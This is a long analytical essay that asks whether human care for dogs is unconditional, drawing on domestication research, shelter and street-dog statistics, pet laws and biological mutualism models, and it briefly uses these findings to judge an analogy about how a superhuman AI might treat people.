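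MacLean and Hare write that juvenile features give dogs an advantage with people. They cite 2013 research by Waller and colleagues, which found that shelter dogs found homes sooner if they raised their inner eyebrows more often. Those dogs may also have been livelier or friendlier in ways that visitors noticed, so eyebrow movement may not fully explain the faster adoptions. Nor does being adopted mean having more puppies, since many shelters neuter their dogs. The research measured a preference in people who had mostly never met the dog before, and a dog cannot have created a preference that visitors already had when they arrived.

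Brain scans provide similar evidence. *Mechanisms of Social Attachment Between Children and Pet Dogs*, a 2024 review, reports that many brain areas involved in emotion, attachment and reward become active when mothers see either their own child or the family dog. This would be expected if dogs engaged the brain systems behind parental love, although the same areas might respond to anyone the mother was fond of. The scans also record only how these women's brains respond after years with a child and a dog, so they cannot show that mothers' brains worked differently before there were dogs.

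### A motive older than dogs

The main alternative to premise 2 is that care for dogs is a by-product of care for children. Human babies are helpless for a long time, and in most societies grandparents, siblings and neighbours help to look after them. These helpers need a caring response that any child's round face, large eyes or whimper can trigger, and a puppy will sometimes trigger it too. Selection against this may have been weak, since ignoring a baby in need is usually a worse mistake than feeding an animal now and then.

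If this is right, people whose ancestors had no history with dogs should warm to puppies as well. Australia comes close to a test of this. People have lived there for at least 50,000 years, as Brumm and colleagues note, and the continent had no member of the dog family before dingoes. Yet Aboriginal families became devoted to the dingo pups they raised. Dingoes have been there for little more than 3,000 years, a short time for a new instinct to evolve, so people probably had this tenderness before dingoes arrived. The test is imperfect because dingoes descend from early dogs, and their pups may have inherited an appealing manner. The seafarers who brought them could also have passed on the custom of treating them as companions.

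Other species set off the same response. Brumm and colleagues, whose account of domestication depends on people raising wolf pups, think Ice Age people may occasionally have raised young bears and foxes too. Trainers at the Austrian centre where Wirobski and colleagues worked consistently felt closer to the animals they had helped raise by hand, many of which were wolves, than to the others. People seem to become attached to a young animal after weeks of feeding and carrying it, whether or not its ancestors evolved to live with people.

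The parental explanation is incomplete. Lambs and piglets are also small and helpless, yet people raise them in huge numbers without naming most of them. Dogs evidently do something more to hold people's affection as they grow up, perhaps by following them about, greeting them and seeking their attention. But these behaviours also engage motives that people have towards one another. Gnanadesikan and colleagues mention that children often include their pets when researchers ask them to name their friends and confidants. A child who names a dog is extending friendship, which is much older than dogs, to an animal.

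Culture offers the most promising defense of premise 2. A community that gives its dogs names and graves teaches its children that dogs deserve them, and those children may treat dogs better than instinct alone would lead them to. The puppies buried near the human dead at Pınarbaşı could be early evidence of such a tradition. Such a tradition would count as a new and lasting motive if people kept valuing dogs for their own sake after the original reasons had gone. But it is hard to show that dogs were responsible for it, because people decide which animals belong in the family, and many societies that live with dogs have never included them.

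### The cuckoo in the nest

Cuckoos show that an animal can gain a lot from another's parental behaviour without improving it. A common cuckoo lays her egg in the nest of a much smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. The chick pushes the warblers' own eggs or chicks out of the nest, then begs with a call so rapid that it sounds like a whole brood. The warblers feed it until it is several times their size.

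The warblers feed the cuckoo chick because they tend to put food into open beaks in their nest, not because they wish to help cuckoos. Judged only by their behaviour, they would seem closely aligned with the cuckoo, since they work all day in its interest and do themselves great harm. Where cuckoos have changed their hosts over many generations, they have made them more suspicious, because birds that throw out odd-looking eggs raise more young of their own. So a party can exploit a motive for a very long time and leave its partner less well disposed to it than before.

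MacLean and Hare's word "hijack" suits the cuckoo better than the dog in one respect. The warbler is mistaken about what it is feeding, whereas a dog owner knows that the dog is not a child. The owner's care is sturdier because it doesn't depend on a deception. Dogs have also given people some help with hunting and guarding and, unlike cuckoo chicks, don't usually kill their hosts' young, so humans have had less reason to evolve resistance. But the motive has the same origin in both cases, since parental care already existed and the newcomer found a way to receive it.

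### What milk did to human genes

Dairy animals have changed human biology. Most mammals stop producing lactase, the enzyme that digests the sugar in milk, after they are weaned. Some people produce it all their lives, a trait called lactase persistence. The genetic variants that cause it became common within the past 10,000 years in several populations that kept animals for milk, with different variants in different parts of the world. Where milk was an important food, adults who could digest it evidently left more surviving children.

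The change made people better at using cattle but did nothing for the cattle themselves. The same farmers went on killing surplus male calves and eating old cows. Natural selection favoured the variant because digesting milk helped the people who carried it, whether or not they loved the animals.

More than 500 human generations have passed since the Pınarbaşı dog, so there has probably been time for dogs to affect human genes as well. Yet geneticists have not identified any human variant that makes people kinder to dogs and that spread after dogs appeared. Such a variant could spread only if people who treated dogs well had more surviving children than people who did not, and the benefits of dogs may have been shared too widely for that. A dog that barks at a leopard warns everybody in the camp, including people who never feed it. If successful hunters shared their meat, neighbours who gave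 the dogs less also gained from the hunting dogs. A variant for digesting milk can spread more easily because only people who can digest milk get its full benefit.

This does not rule out an effect. Dogs may have worked harder for people who fed them well, and families with good dogs may have prospered. Such a preference would also depend on many genes with small effects, which are much harder to trace than lactase persistence. These are reasons to keep looking, but premise 2 cannot be based on an effect that nobody has found.

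Some of the literature on dogs and human evolution claims less than its titles might suggest. A 2026 review by Kyle Smith of North Carolina State University argues that anthropologists should study dogs alongside primates. Smith's examples include starch digestion, according to *Dogs and Human Evolution*, an Anthropology.net article about the review. Bronze Age dogs in Italy did not yet have the extra amylase genes that set dogs apart from wolves, but their gut microbes produced large amounts of the enzyme. Smith suggests that the microbes let dogs eat starch, and that natural selection could then act on the dogs' own ability to digest it. People may have coped with milk in a similar way, since those who consume dairy without lactase persistence have more of a gut bacterium that can break down milk sugar.

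In this example dogs serve as a comparison, not as a cause of any change in people. The Anthropology.net article describes dogs as good evidence about human history but weaker as independent tests of how humans adapted, because they have shared so much of people's lives. This is a fair criticism, and the same shared history makes any effect of dogs on humans hard to detect. The two species moved to the same places and often ate the same food. If some human gene became more common as dogs spread, a new diet or a new climate might explain it just as well.

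### Did dogs help to tame us?

A bolder hypothesis starts from the idea that humans domesticated themselves. On this view, our ancestors became less aggressive because aggressive individuals had fewer children, and they also acquired smaller teeth and more childlike faces, as many domestic animals have. Benítez-Burraco, Pörtl and Jung (2021), in *Did Dog Domestication Contribute to Language Evolution?*, propose that dogs sped this up. They argue that living with another species lowers stress, which makes people more sociable. Accepting dogs into human social life would also have required more tolerance. Calmer and more tolerant people could then have developed more complex languages, partly because the brain circuits that restrain aggression also help form sentences.

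This would be a real change in human minds, and a heritable one if it worked through selection. Benítez-Burraco and colleagues call it the "more debatable" part of their paper and acknowledge that nobody has properly tested it. Their best genetic evidence is that some of the same genes show signs of selection in dogs and in modern humans. But two species can adapt to social life separately and end up with changes in the same genes. One region under selection in dogs corresponds to the region missing in Williams syndrome, a rare condition that makes people unusually sociable. That may help explain why dogs are so friendly, but it does not suggest that dogs made people friendlier.

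The dates cause more trouble. Benítez-Burraco and colleagues suggest that dog domestication began perhaps 35,000 years ago or earlier, when signs of human self-domestication were strongest. They relied partly on supposed early dogs from Europe, but the best-known of these were wolves. Dogs could still have originated that early, but if they appeared much later, they came after the changes they were supposed to have encouraged.

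Researchers also dispute whether humans domesticated themselves. Shilton, Breski and colleagues (2020), in *Human Social Evolution*, quote Darwin's objection that man's "breeding has never long been controlled". They add that human evolution seems to differ from dog evolution in important ways. Human brains grew for most of our history, while dogs have smaller brains than wolves. Humans cooperate unusually well with one another, but dogs are worse than wolves at cooperating with their own kind. Shilton and colleagues think our ancestors evolved better control over their emotions, including the ability to call up aggression when it was useful. They think much of this began with *Homo erectus*, well over a million years before the first dog.

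Tasmania is a difficult case for the view that dogs played a large role in shaping human minds. The rising sea cut the island off from the rest of Australia about 11,000 years ago, and Brumm and colleagues report that dingoes apparently never reached it. Its people had no dogs until Europeans arrived, yet they had their own languages and societies.

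## How much human care for dogs depends on circumstances

Even if dogs only triggered a kindness that people already had, that kindness could serve dogs' interests (premise 3) and last when it becomes a burden (premise 4). People going to a lot of trouble for a dog that was no use to them would be good evidence for both. The earliest case that might qualify is about 14,200 years old.

### The puppy from Bonn-Oberkassel

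In 1914, quarry workers at Oberkassel, now a suburb of Bonn, found the skeletons of a man of about 40 and a woman of about 25, along with part of a dog's skeleton. Someone had covered all three with basalt slabs and a large amount of red pigment. Janssens, Giemsch and colleagues examined the remains in *A new look at an old dog* (2018) and concluded that the dog died at about 28 weeks old, after at least six weeks of repeated illness.

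The diagnosis comes mostly from the dog's teeth. Enamel forms gradually, and a serious illness can interrupt this and leave a groove across the tooth. One of the dog's canine teeth has three such grooves, which Janssens and colleagues matched to illnesses at about 19, 21 and 23 weeks of age. The puppy also had severe gum disease, which normally affects old dogs, and two of its premolars had never developed. Distemper, a viral infection, could explain all this, because it damages developing teeth and tends to infect dogs with weak immune systems.

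Distemper lasts about three weeks and causes fever, vomiting and diarrhoea, then pneumonia. Between 80 and 90 percent of infected dogs die in the second week. Janssens and colleagues argue that a puppy could hardly have survived three bouts unless people had kept it warm and clean and given it water. They believe people acted out of compassion, since a sick, untrained puppy could not have been useful.

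The researchers acknowledge that the distemper diagnosis is uncertain, because vets confirm distemper from soft tissue and none has survived. Malnutrition, stress and other infections can leave similar grooves in the teeth of several mammals. Wear on one canine tooth would fit the compulsive stone-chewing seen in some dogs with late-stage distemper, but dogs without distemper can have the same wear.

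Distemper also may not have existed yet. Uhl, Kelderhouse and colleagues (2019), in *New world origin of canine distemper*, argue that it became established in dogs only after measles epidemics struck the Indigenous peoples of South America between the 1500s and the 1700s. The two viruses are closely related, and the first known description of distemper in dogs dates from 1735. Uhl and colleagues also found no signs of it in 96 dogs that lived in Virginia before Columbus, though this evidence is fairly weak because puppies that die quickly do so before they develop grooved teeth. If the theory is right, the Oberkassel puppy had some other illness, and nobody knows how deadly it was. That would weaken the case for nursing, which depends heavily on the death rate from distemper.

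The puppy was evidently ill several times and survived for a while, so human care remains a reasonable explanation. It is harder to judge whether the care was selfless. Janssens and colleagues think that dogs would have been valuable for hunting as woodland replaced the open steppe, and people might have thought a few weeks of nursing worthwhile for years of help. The researchers cannot tell whether the puppy died of its illness or whether people killed it to put it in the grave, and people who were fond of it could have nursed it and then killed it.

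### Care at a cost today

Modern pets provide much more evidence that people care for animals they have no practical use for. Most pet dogs in rich countries do no work, yet Americans spent about $152 billion on pets of all kinds in 2024. Since 2014, every US state has treated serious cruelty to animals as a felony, so dogs have some legal protection even from their owners.

Spending is weak evidence for premise 4, because most of it comes from people who can afford it. Hurricane Katrina was a harder test, because many shelters and rescue boats would not take animals when the storm hit New Orleans in 2005. In a survey the following year, 44 percent of the people who had not evacuated said they stayed at least partly because they did not want to leave their pets. Some of them were risking their lives. Many other owners left their animals behind, some expecting to be back within days. In 2006,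 Congress required state and local emergency plans to provide for pets, which made it easier for owners to stay loyal to them.

So some people make great sacrifices to care for dogs, and for those dogs premise 4 seems to hold. But the argument about AI depends on how people treat dogs in general, because a superhuman AI that cared about only a few favourite people would do little for everyone else.

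### How many dogs live with people

Nobody has counted the world's dogs, and estimates differ most on how many live freely. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH)'s *Stepping up dog population management to achieve rabies elimination* and Hansen Wheat and Wynne's *The unfulfilled potential of dogs in studying behavioural evolution during the Anthropocene* both give a high share. WellBeing International's *Global Dog Populations* gives a much lower one.

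| Source | Dogs worldwide | Share living freely |
|---|---|---|
| WOAH | More than 700 million | 75% roam unsupervised |
| Hansen Wheat and Wynne | 800 million to 1 billion | About 80% do not live as pets |
| WellBeing International | About 800 million | 35–40% are street dogs |

Part of the disagreement is about definitions, because a dog that sleeps in a family's yard and wanders the village all day is both roaming and owned. *Reproductive Control in Dogs with Emphasis on Anti-GnRH Immunocastration* reports that about 75 percent of dogs roam and breed freely but fewer than 10 percent are truly ownerless. Local surveys vary widely. In Zambia, *Rabies vaccinations at the rural–urban divide* found that 65 percent of the dogs in surveyed households roamed freely. It found no ownerless dogs, but household surveys are poorly suited to finding them. *Spatial distribution and population dynamics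 of free-roaming (stray and semi-domiciled) dogs* reports that about 40 percent of free-roaming dogs in the Brazilian city of Foz do Iguaçu had no confirmed owner.

Estimates of dog populations are uncertain even in rich countries. WellBeing International lists 140 dogs per 1,000 people in the United Kingdom, which would be a little over 9 million dogs. The Independent has since reported research that combined records from vets, insurers and charities and put the total at more than 13 million.

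WellBeing International sees dogs moving steadily from the streets into homes. About a quarter of American dogs were street dogs in the 1960s, but very few are today. In most rich countries, at least 90 percent of dogs are now private, meaning someone has some control over their movements, whereas in poorer countries nearly all rural dogs are street dogs. India has an estimated 62 million street dogs and about 14 million owned ones, according to *Technology for Improving Street Dog Welfare and Capturing Data in Digital Format*.

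People also control less of dogs' breeding than pet owners might expect. Hansen Wheat and Wynne estimate that about 90 percent of dogs reproduce outside human control. They start from an American study in which people controlled only half of matings, apply that share to the 20 percent of the world's dogs that live as pets, and assume that nobody controls the breeding of the rest. This rough calculation relies on one country's figure. It also leaves out neutering, the most complete form of control, because neutered dogs don't appear in a count of matings.

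### What happens to street puppies

The best evidence on how free-ranging dogs fare comes from West Bengal in India. *High early life mortality in free-ranging dogs is largely influenced by humans* (Paul, Sen Majumder and colleagues, 2016) tracked 364 puppies from 95 litters in seven areas over five years, identifying each by its coat. Only 19 percent were still there at seven months, around the age at which dogs can first breed. People were responsible for 63 percent of the losses, natural causes such as disease and starvation accounted for 32 percent, and the cause of the other 5 percent was unclear.

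These figures imply that people killed or took away about half of all the puppies. Along with road accidents, beatings and poisonings, Paul and colleagues counted every puppy that someone carried off and did not bring back. They treated these puppies as dead because they had left the breeding population. Some of the older puppies that went missing had probably left to live elsewhere, so the true death rate was lower than 81 percent, though nobody knows by how much.

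The puppies that people carried off are particularly relevant to premise 3. Children took most of them and preferred males. Some puppies became pets, but Paul and colleagues observed that most were soon abandoned and usually starved, or met aggression from unfamiliar adult dogs. Half of the males were gone by about 80 days of age, compared with about 112 days for the females. The children's affection was probably real, but it was too brief to help the puppies, and a puppy's appeal to people could shorten its life.

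High mortality alone does not show that people treat street dogs worse than nature would. The average litter had four puppies. If a female has three litters in her lifetime, she produces 12 puppies, and in a stable population only two of them can survive to replace her and a mate. That is 17 percent, close to what Paul and colleagues found. If people stopped harming puppies, the population would grow until hunger or disease killed more of them, unless the dogs had fewer litters. The same limit applies to wild animals. A dog population can therefore be large even when most puppies die young.

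Some adult street dogs are in good condition. In Foz do Iguaçu, 77 percent of the free-roaming dogs were at an ideal weight for their build. But *Technology for Improving Street Dog Welfare and Capturing Data in Digital Format* estimates that in India even spayed female street dogs live only 3.8 years on average. Premise 3 is therefore much better supported for household pets than for street dogs, and it is hard to defend for dogs as a whole.

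### When people expected a war

In the first week of September 1939, Londoners had about 400,000 cats and dogs put down, roughly a quarter of those in the city, according to the historian Hilda Kean. No law required the killing, and no bombs had fallen on London. A government-backed committee had advised owners to send their pets to the countryside if they could, and suggested that killing them was the kindest alternative. Public air-raid shelters did not admit animals, and people expected gas attacks and food shortages. Animal charities urged owners to wait, but queues formed outside their clinics.

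Many of these owners probably believed they were sparing their pets a worse death. If so, they still cared about the animals, which died because their owners misjudged what was coming. Any party that relies on a stronger one's goodwill faces this danger, since goodwill does not prevent mistakes and the weaker party may be unable to object.

About three quarters of London's cats and dogs survived that week, and many owners went on to share their own rations with them, which is evidence for premise 4. Conditions were much worse during the siege of Leningrad. In the winter of 1941–42, starving people ate most of the city's dogs and cats, although a few owners kept theirs alive. It would be harsh to blame anyone for that, but it counts against the premise.

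### Killing in shelters

In peacetime, people have killed far more dogs because there were too many of them. *Dog Population & Dog Sheltering Trends in the United States of America* (Rowan and Kartal, 2018) cites an estimate that American shelters killed 13.5 million dogs and cats in 1973, equal to about a fifth of all owned dogs and cats. Most shelters killed over 90 percent of the animals they took in. Holding animals for a few days and then killing them used up the shelters' budgets, leaving very little for preventing unwanted litters.

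The number has since fallen by more than 95 percent. In 2025, shelters killed about 597,000 dogs and cats, including 320,000 dogs, according to *U.S. Animal Shelter Statistics* from the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (ASPCA). GreaterGood's *Cities Across America Push To End Preventable Shelter Deaths* reports a lower total of about 396,000 from Best Friends, another charity. The 1973 figure came from a survey of shelters and is less reliable than either of these, but the decline is far too large to be a counting error.

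Much of the decline in killing came from having fewer dogs in need of a home, which made it easier to treat each one well. Americans may well have grown fonder of dogs over this period too, but that does not seem to have been the main cause. Owners began neutering their pets, so fewer unwanted puppies were born. In Los Angeles, about 11 percent of licensed dogs were neutered in 1971, half were within a few years, and nearly all are today. Many cities charged owners more to license a dog that could still breed. Rowan and Kartal say they cannot prove what caused the decline, but they find that adoption made a difference only from about 2010. Between 2009 and 2017, the rise in dog adoptions was only about a quarter the size of the fall in killing.

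The trend can also reverse. In the United Kingdom and Ireland, local councils must hold stray dogs for several days before rehoming them or putting them down. Hale, McCormack and Mullan (2026), in *Increased Intake and Use of Euthanasia in Dog Shelters in the UK*, asked all 403 councils for their records, and 254 sent usable data. Among councils that reported both figures, the share of dogs killed rose from 1.9 percent in 2021 to 6.3 percent in 2023. The increase was steepest for the XL Bully, a large, muscular type of dog involved in several fatal attacks. Councils that reported breeds killed one XL Bully in 2021 and 150 in 2023, when the British government announced a ban on the type. Councils still handle far fewer strays than they did in 2000.

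Owners often give up a dog because of their own circumstances. Owners surrendered about 30 percent of the animals that entered American shelters in 2025, and the ASPCA says that a lack of affordable veterinary care and pet-friendly housing makes it harder for people to keep their pets. In a survey backed by the pet-food company Mars and reported by Petfood Industry, about 15 percent of pet owners across 20 countries were considering giving up a pet within the next year, though most of them may never do it.

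### Street dogs and the law

Until recently, Turkey was known for tolerating its street dogs. A 2004 law told towns to neuter and vaccinate them and then return them to where they came from. After attacks and traffic accidents, parliament passed a law in July 2024 that requires towns to remove the dogs and keep them in shelters until someone adopts them. It also allows vets to kill dogs that are aggressive or incurably ill. The campaign group Humane World for Animals estimates that Turkey has about 4 million street dogs. When the law passed, shelters had room for roughly 105,000, or about one dog in forty, and towns have until the end of 2028 to build more. The main opposition party challenged the law, but the Constitutional Court upheld it in May 2025.

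India's Supreme Court changed its orders on street dogs twice within a few months. On 11 August 2025, after reports of children dying of rabies, two judges ordered the authorities in and around Delhi to round up street dogs and never release them. Animal lovers protested, and Delhi had almost nowhere to put the dogs. On 22 August, three other judges changed the order so that all but rabid and aggressive dogs could return to their streets after being neutered and vaccinated. They also allowed people to feed street dogs only in designated places. In November, the court ordered the permanent removal of dogs from schools, hospitals, sports grounds, and bus and railway stations.

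The people who wanted the dogs gone had serious reasons. Rabies kills about 59,000 people a year, nearly all of them infected by dogs. WOAH says that vaccinating at least 70 percent of the dogs in affected areas, together with other measures, would end these deaths without mass killing. But that takes years of funding and organization, and the parents of a bitten child may not be willing to wait. In both countries, some residents fed and defended the dogs while others feared them, and the outcome depended on which group could persuade a court or a parliament. Even a dog that had been friendly for years could be removed because of what other dogs had done.

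### Dogs that lost their work or their people

Affection can protect dogs that are no longer useful, but only if they suit people's tastes. Turnspits were small, long-bodied dogs that ran inside a wheel in British kitchens to turn the roasting meat. Mechanical spits made them unnecessary, and by about 1900 they had died out. Few people seem to have wanted them as pets. Irish wolfhounds also lost their work and became very rare after hunters killed off Ireland's wolves in the 18th century. But people admired wolfhounds for their size and history, and Victorian enthusiasts revived the breed, partly by crossing the remaining dogs with deerhounds.

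Coast Salish women, Indigenous to the Pacific coast of North America, kept woolly dogs apart from other dogs to preserve their thick coats, fed them fish, and sheared them for wool to weave into blankets. The breed disappeared around 1900, and the usual explanation was that cheap factory-made blankets had made it unnecessary. Coast Salish elders say instead that colonial authorities suppressed weaving and pressed families to give up their dogs. Epidemics had also killed most of the people who knew how to look after them.

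Much the same happened across the Americas, where European settlers' dogs replaced almost all the native ones. Dogs had arrived from Siberia by about 10,000 years ago and spread through both continents with Indigenous peoples. Researchers suspect the native dogs disappeared through a combination of new diseases, killing by colonists, and interbreeding with European dogs, which many people preferred. If Uhl and colleagues are right, the measles epidemics that devastated Indigenous people also gave rise to canine distemper. Native dogs may have had devoted owners, but those owners could not protect the dogs once a more powerful group of people took over.

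### South Korea's ban on dog meat

Human care for dogs can also expand. In January 2024, South Korea's National Assembly voted 208 to 0 to ban the breeding, slaughter and sale of dogs for meat. From February 2027, people who slaughter dogs for food can face up to three years in prison, though eating the meat is not itself a crime. Earlier attempts at a ban had failed for decades. By 2024 many more Koreans had pet dogs, and surveys showed that few still ate dog meat.

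This is good evidence that living with dogs can change how people treat dogs they will never meet. The dogs on the meat farms did nothing to bring the ban about, but pet dogs may have helped by winning over voters and politicians. If so, it is one of the better examples of the cultural change that premise 2 requires. However, the ban came when most Koreans had little to give up, and pigs received no similar protection. The ban did impose real costs on farmers, who had to close their businesses in return for compensation. It was also unclear what would happen to the nearly half a million dogs still on the farms, because shelters lacked room for that many and few families wanted such large dogs.

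### Success without welfare or control

Dogs are extremely successful by evolutionary standards. *Counting Dogs* (Rowan, 2020) reports that they outnumber every other member of the dog family by at least 100 to 1. But evolutionary success doesn't guarantee that a dog will have a good life or any control over it.

Neutering prevents a dog from having puppies, which is a disaster for that dog in evolutionary terms. Yet it may help the dog live longer, and by reducing the number of unwanted puppies, it has probably done more than anything else to keep American dogs from being killed in shelters. It is also about as much control as one animal can have over another. A person who wanted a superhuman AI to treat them like a well-loved pet would have to consider whether the AI would have that kind of control over them.

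French bulldogs, by contrast, are popular but prone to poor health. In 2022 they became the most commonly registered breed in the United States, ending the Labrador's 31 years in first place. Their flat faces can make it hard for them to breathe, exercise or cool down. In a 2024 study of more than 580,000 British dogs, Kirsten McMillan and colleagues found that French bulldogs lived a median of 9.8 years, compared with 12.5 for all the dogs in the study. Most French bulldog litters need a caesarean, so the breed could hardly continue without vets.

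Affection led people to breed dogs with this problem. They like flat faces and big eyes, probably for the same reasons that they like babies' faces, and many spend a great deal on the dogs' treatment. In one British survey, more than half of the owners whose dogs showed signs of obstructed breathing said that their dog had no breathing problem. They seem to have taken the snoring and gasping as normal for the breed. These owners love their dogs but are not well aligned with them by Conitzer's standard, which is doing what the other party would want by its own concepts.

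### What dogs can do when care fails

People keep many pets that aren't useful to them, so care evidently doesn't depend on usefulness. Affection alone is not enough, because loving owners had their pets killed in 1939. Dogs have done best when particular people were attached to them and could afford to keep them, and when not too many other dogs were competing for homes. Fear of bites or rabies can outweigh these advantages, especially for dogs that nobody owns. The law can protect dogs from a bad owner, but parliaments and courts can change it, and it offers little protection if the people who want to uphold it have lost power. Human care for dogs is therefore conditional, and premise 4 is false as a general claim, although some owners meet its standard.

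A dog has few ways to respond when conditions change. It can sometimes find another person to feed it. Hansen Wheat and Wynne note that abandoned pets can become scavengers and scavengers can become pets. It is much harder for a dog to leave people altogether, as the first wolves around human camps could. A small number of dogs live by hunting, but Rowan writes that very few survive and breed successfully away from humans.

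A dog can also bite, which may make an individual person leave it alone. But people respond to biting as a group. They muzzle or kill the dog, and may pass laws against every dog that resembles it, as they did with XL Bullies. Dogs cannot organize in response or promise to behave better in exchange for being spared.

Dogs get their most effective help from humans. In Delhi, it took 11 days of protests and legal argument to overturn an order to lock up the city's street dogs permanently. The dogs had contributed by being likeable to enough people over the years, but they could not have known about the court case, and people argued both sides of it.

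## What keeps a stronger partner in an unequal mutualism

Human care for dogs depends on conditions that dogs cannot control. Many other species also rely on a partner that could exploit or abandon them, and some of these partnerships have lasted for millions of years. Biologists have found several mechanisms that can sustain such a mutualism, and none of them requires either side to care about the other. A weaker party might be safe without having aligned the stronger one, if the right mechanism is in place.

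### Benefits that cost nothing to give

A by-product benefit is one that a party gives by doing what already suits it. A dog that barks at strangers gives its owner this kind of benefit, since it would bark anyway.

A partnership between wild dolphins and fishers in southern Brazil comes close to a pure case. *Synchronous human–dolphin foraging increases fishing success despite prey unpredictability* (2026) describes how each side solves the other's problem. Dolphins struggle to catch single fish in a large, fast school of mullet. The fishers can catch much of a school at once, but they cannot see the fish in the murky water from shore. The dolphins herd the mullet towards the shallows, then dive suddenly or slap the water, and the fishers take this as the signal to throw their nets. The nets disorient the mullet, making them easier for the dolphins to catch. When the two synchronize, fishers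 are 17 times more likely to catch mullet and dolphins are nearly three times more likely to succeed, according to *Facilitative interspecific interactions in marine vertebrates across scales*.

Dolphins and fishers can each punish the other by staying away, but neither has much reason to, because neither gives up fish for the other's sake. But the arrangement lasts only while their two ways of fishing happen to fit together. According to the same review, when mullet are scarce or the timing is poor, one side may gain nothing or start stealing from the other. *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* (2022) lists seven dolphin populations that fish with people or did so recently, and three of those partnerships are no longer active.

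### Linked fates

Partners can also depend on each other so closely that each does better when the other thrives. Biologists call this partner fidelity feedback. *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes* (2022) gives the example of a host that feeds its microbes and so has more microbes to help it. The partners have to stay together long enough for the one that helps to benefit in return.

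One way to test this mechanism is to break the link between a partner's survival and its host's health. Herrera, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Molecular causes of an evolutionary shift along the parasitism–mutualism continuum*, did this with bacteria that live inside amoebae. Bacteria that stay with one host and its descendants benefit from the host's health. When the researchers made the bacteria's survival depend on reaching new hosts instead, the bacteria became more infectious and more harmful to the amoebae. This shift involved genetic changes and a marked switch in which genes were active.

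When two partners' survival is linked, neither has to punish the other. A bacterium that kills its only host, for instance, also loses its home. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* (2025) modeled fungi that supply plants with nutrients in exchange for carbon. It found that mutual benefit alone could keep the partnership stable under some conditions, contrary to some earlier theory.

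Most dogs depend on their owners more than their owners depend on them. A dog goes hungry if its owner does, but most owners would survive losing their dog. Arctic travellers who relied on sled dogs were an exception, since they could die if the dogs did.

### Leaving and punishing

In partner choice, a party that gets a bad deal goes elsewhere. *Free to choose* (2022) calls this having an "outside option". Cleaner wrasse are small reef fish that eat parasites off larger fish, called clients, but they also like to bite off the clients' protective mucus, which is cheating. Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, cite field research in which clients preferred cleaning stations with two cleaners over those with one, and later research found that pairs gave better service. These clients can sanction a cleaner by swimming to another station. A client whose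 home range contains only one station can chase a cleaner that bites it but can't switch to another station.

Legumes such as soybeans and peas cannot choose their partners so easily. They house bacteria called rhizobia in small root swellings, or nodules. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them carbon. Fixing nitrogen takes a lot of energy, so a strain that stopped doing it would have more energy for its own growth while other strains kept the plant alive. Peas cannot tell which strains fix nitrogen before the nodules form (*Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, 2017), so they can respond to a bad partner only after it is inside the root.

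Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues (2003), in *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism*, tested whether soybeans penalise such partners. They stopped a normal strain of the bacteria from fixing nitrogen by replacing the air around them with a mixture of argon and oxygen. They did this to whole plants, half of a root system and single nodules. The bacteria's reproductive success fell by about 50 percent. The plants seemed to be cutting the oxygen supply to nodules that fixed no nitrogen, and selection would favour any plant that wasted less on them.

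In a follow-up, Kiers (2006) let the bacteria fix nitrogen at about 1, 17, 33, 50 or 100 percent of their potential and found that their fitness rose with the amount they fixed. However, *Experimental and modelling approach to the legume-Rhizobium interaction* found no sign of sanctions in soybeans carrying both a normal strain and a mutant that could not fix nitrogen. The result may depend on when researchers count the bacteria. In earlier work on peas, the number of living bacteria in penalised nodules had not fallen after 28 days but had dropped sharply after 56.

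Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, also looked at nodules that contained both a good strain of rhizobia and a useless one. The plants penalised the whole nodule, treating both strains alike.

The plant has more power because it has many nodules, while each bacterium inside a nodule has only one plant. Bacteria that stop fixing nitrogen trigger the penalty. Pollination by insects that lay eggs in the flowers can work similarly. Fig trees send more resources to fruits that wasps have pollinated, and yuccas drop flowers that moths have pollinated poorly, according to *Carbon allocation and competition maintain variation in plant root mutualisms* (2018). In all these cases the larger host sanctions the smaller partner, which keeps the partnership going mainly by making the smaller partner useful to the host. Sanctions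 therefore help explain why dogs came to suit people, but they are much less help in explaining why people would look after dogs.

### How little the stronger side has to give

A stable partnership can still be a very bad deal for one side. *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations* (Frean and Abraham, 2004) models a host and the microbes living inside it. Each side can help the other to any degree from 0 (none) to 1 (full). In one example, a side that helps fully loses 1 and the other side gains 4, so if both help fully, each gains a net 3.

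If the host returns only a fraction *m* of the help it gets, a microbe that helps fully gains 4*m* − 1, and one that does nothing gains 0. The microbe therefore does better by helping as long as *m* is above one quarter. The host gains 4 − *m*, so it does best by returning just over a quarter, which leaves it with almost 3.75 and the microbe with barely more than 0. Frean and Abraham call such a host a miser.

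This outcome requires the microbes to adapt much faster than the host. In a simulation with 100 hosts, each containing 25 microbes, the hosts evolved into misers and most of the microbes became almost unconditionally helpful. The microbes' average payoff stayed below a tenth of the hosts'.

Frean and Abraham expect real hosts to give their microbes more than the hosts in their model do, partly because microbes in the model can't leave. They compare microbes that can leave to employees who can look for another job. But they add that hosts would then gain from making it harder to leave. A garden fence, for example, keeps a pet dog from wandering off.

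### The Red King

Biologists call evolutionary arms races "Red Queen" races, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. In a race between a parasite and its host, the faster-evolving side has an advantage. *The Red King Effect* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2003) found that the opposite can happen in a mutualism, where the slower-evolving species is likely to get more than its share.

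In the model, the two species are like two drivers stuck behind the same snowdrift. Each driver gains 2 if the snow is cleared. A driver who shovels alone loses 1, and if both shovel, each loses 0.5. Each species has generous members, who shovel, and selfish members, who stay in the car. In each cell of the table, species 1's payoff comes first.

| | Species 2 generous | Species 2 selfish |
|---|---|---|
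| **Species 1 generous** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 2 |
| **Species 1 selfish** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

When one species is generous, the other does better by being selfish, and vice versa. So the two species end up in one of two lopsided arrangements, in which one is entirely generous and gets 1 while the other is entirely selfish and gets 2.

To see why the slower species usually gets the 2, let *y* be the share of the other species that is generous. A generous individual gets 1 + 0.5*y* on average and a selfish one gets 2*y*, so selfish individuals do better only when *y* is above two thirds. If both species start below that level, generosity spreads in both, and the faster species usually passes two thirds first. Selfish individuals then do better in the slower species, so it becomes selfish while the faster one stays generous.

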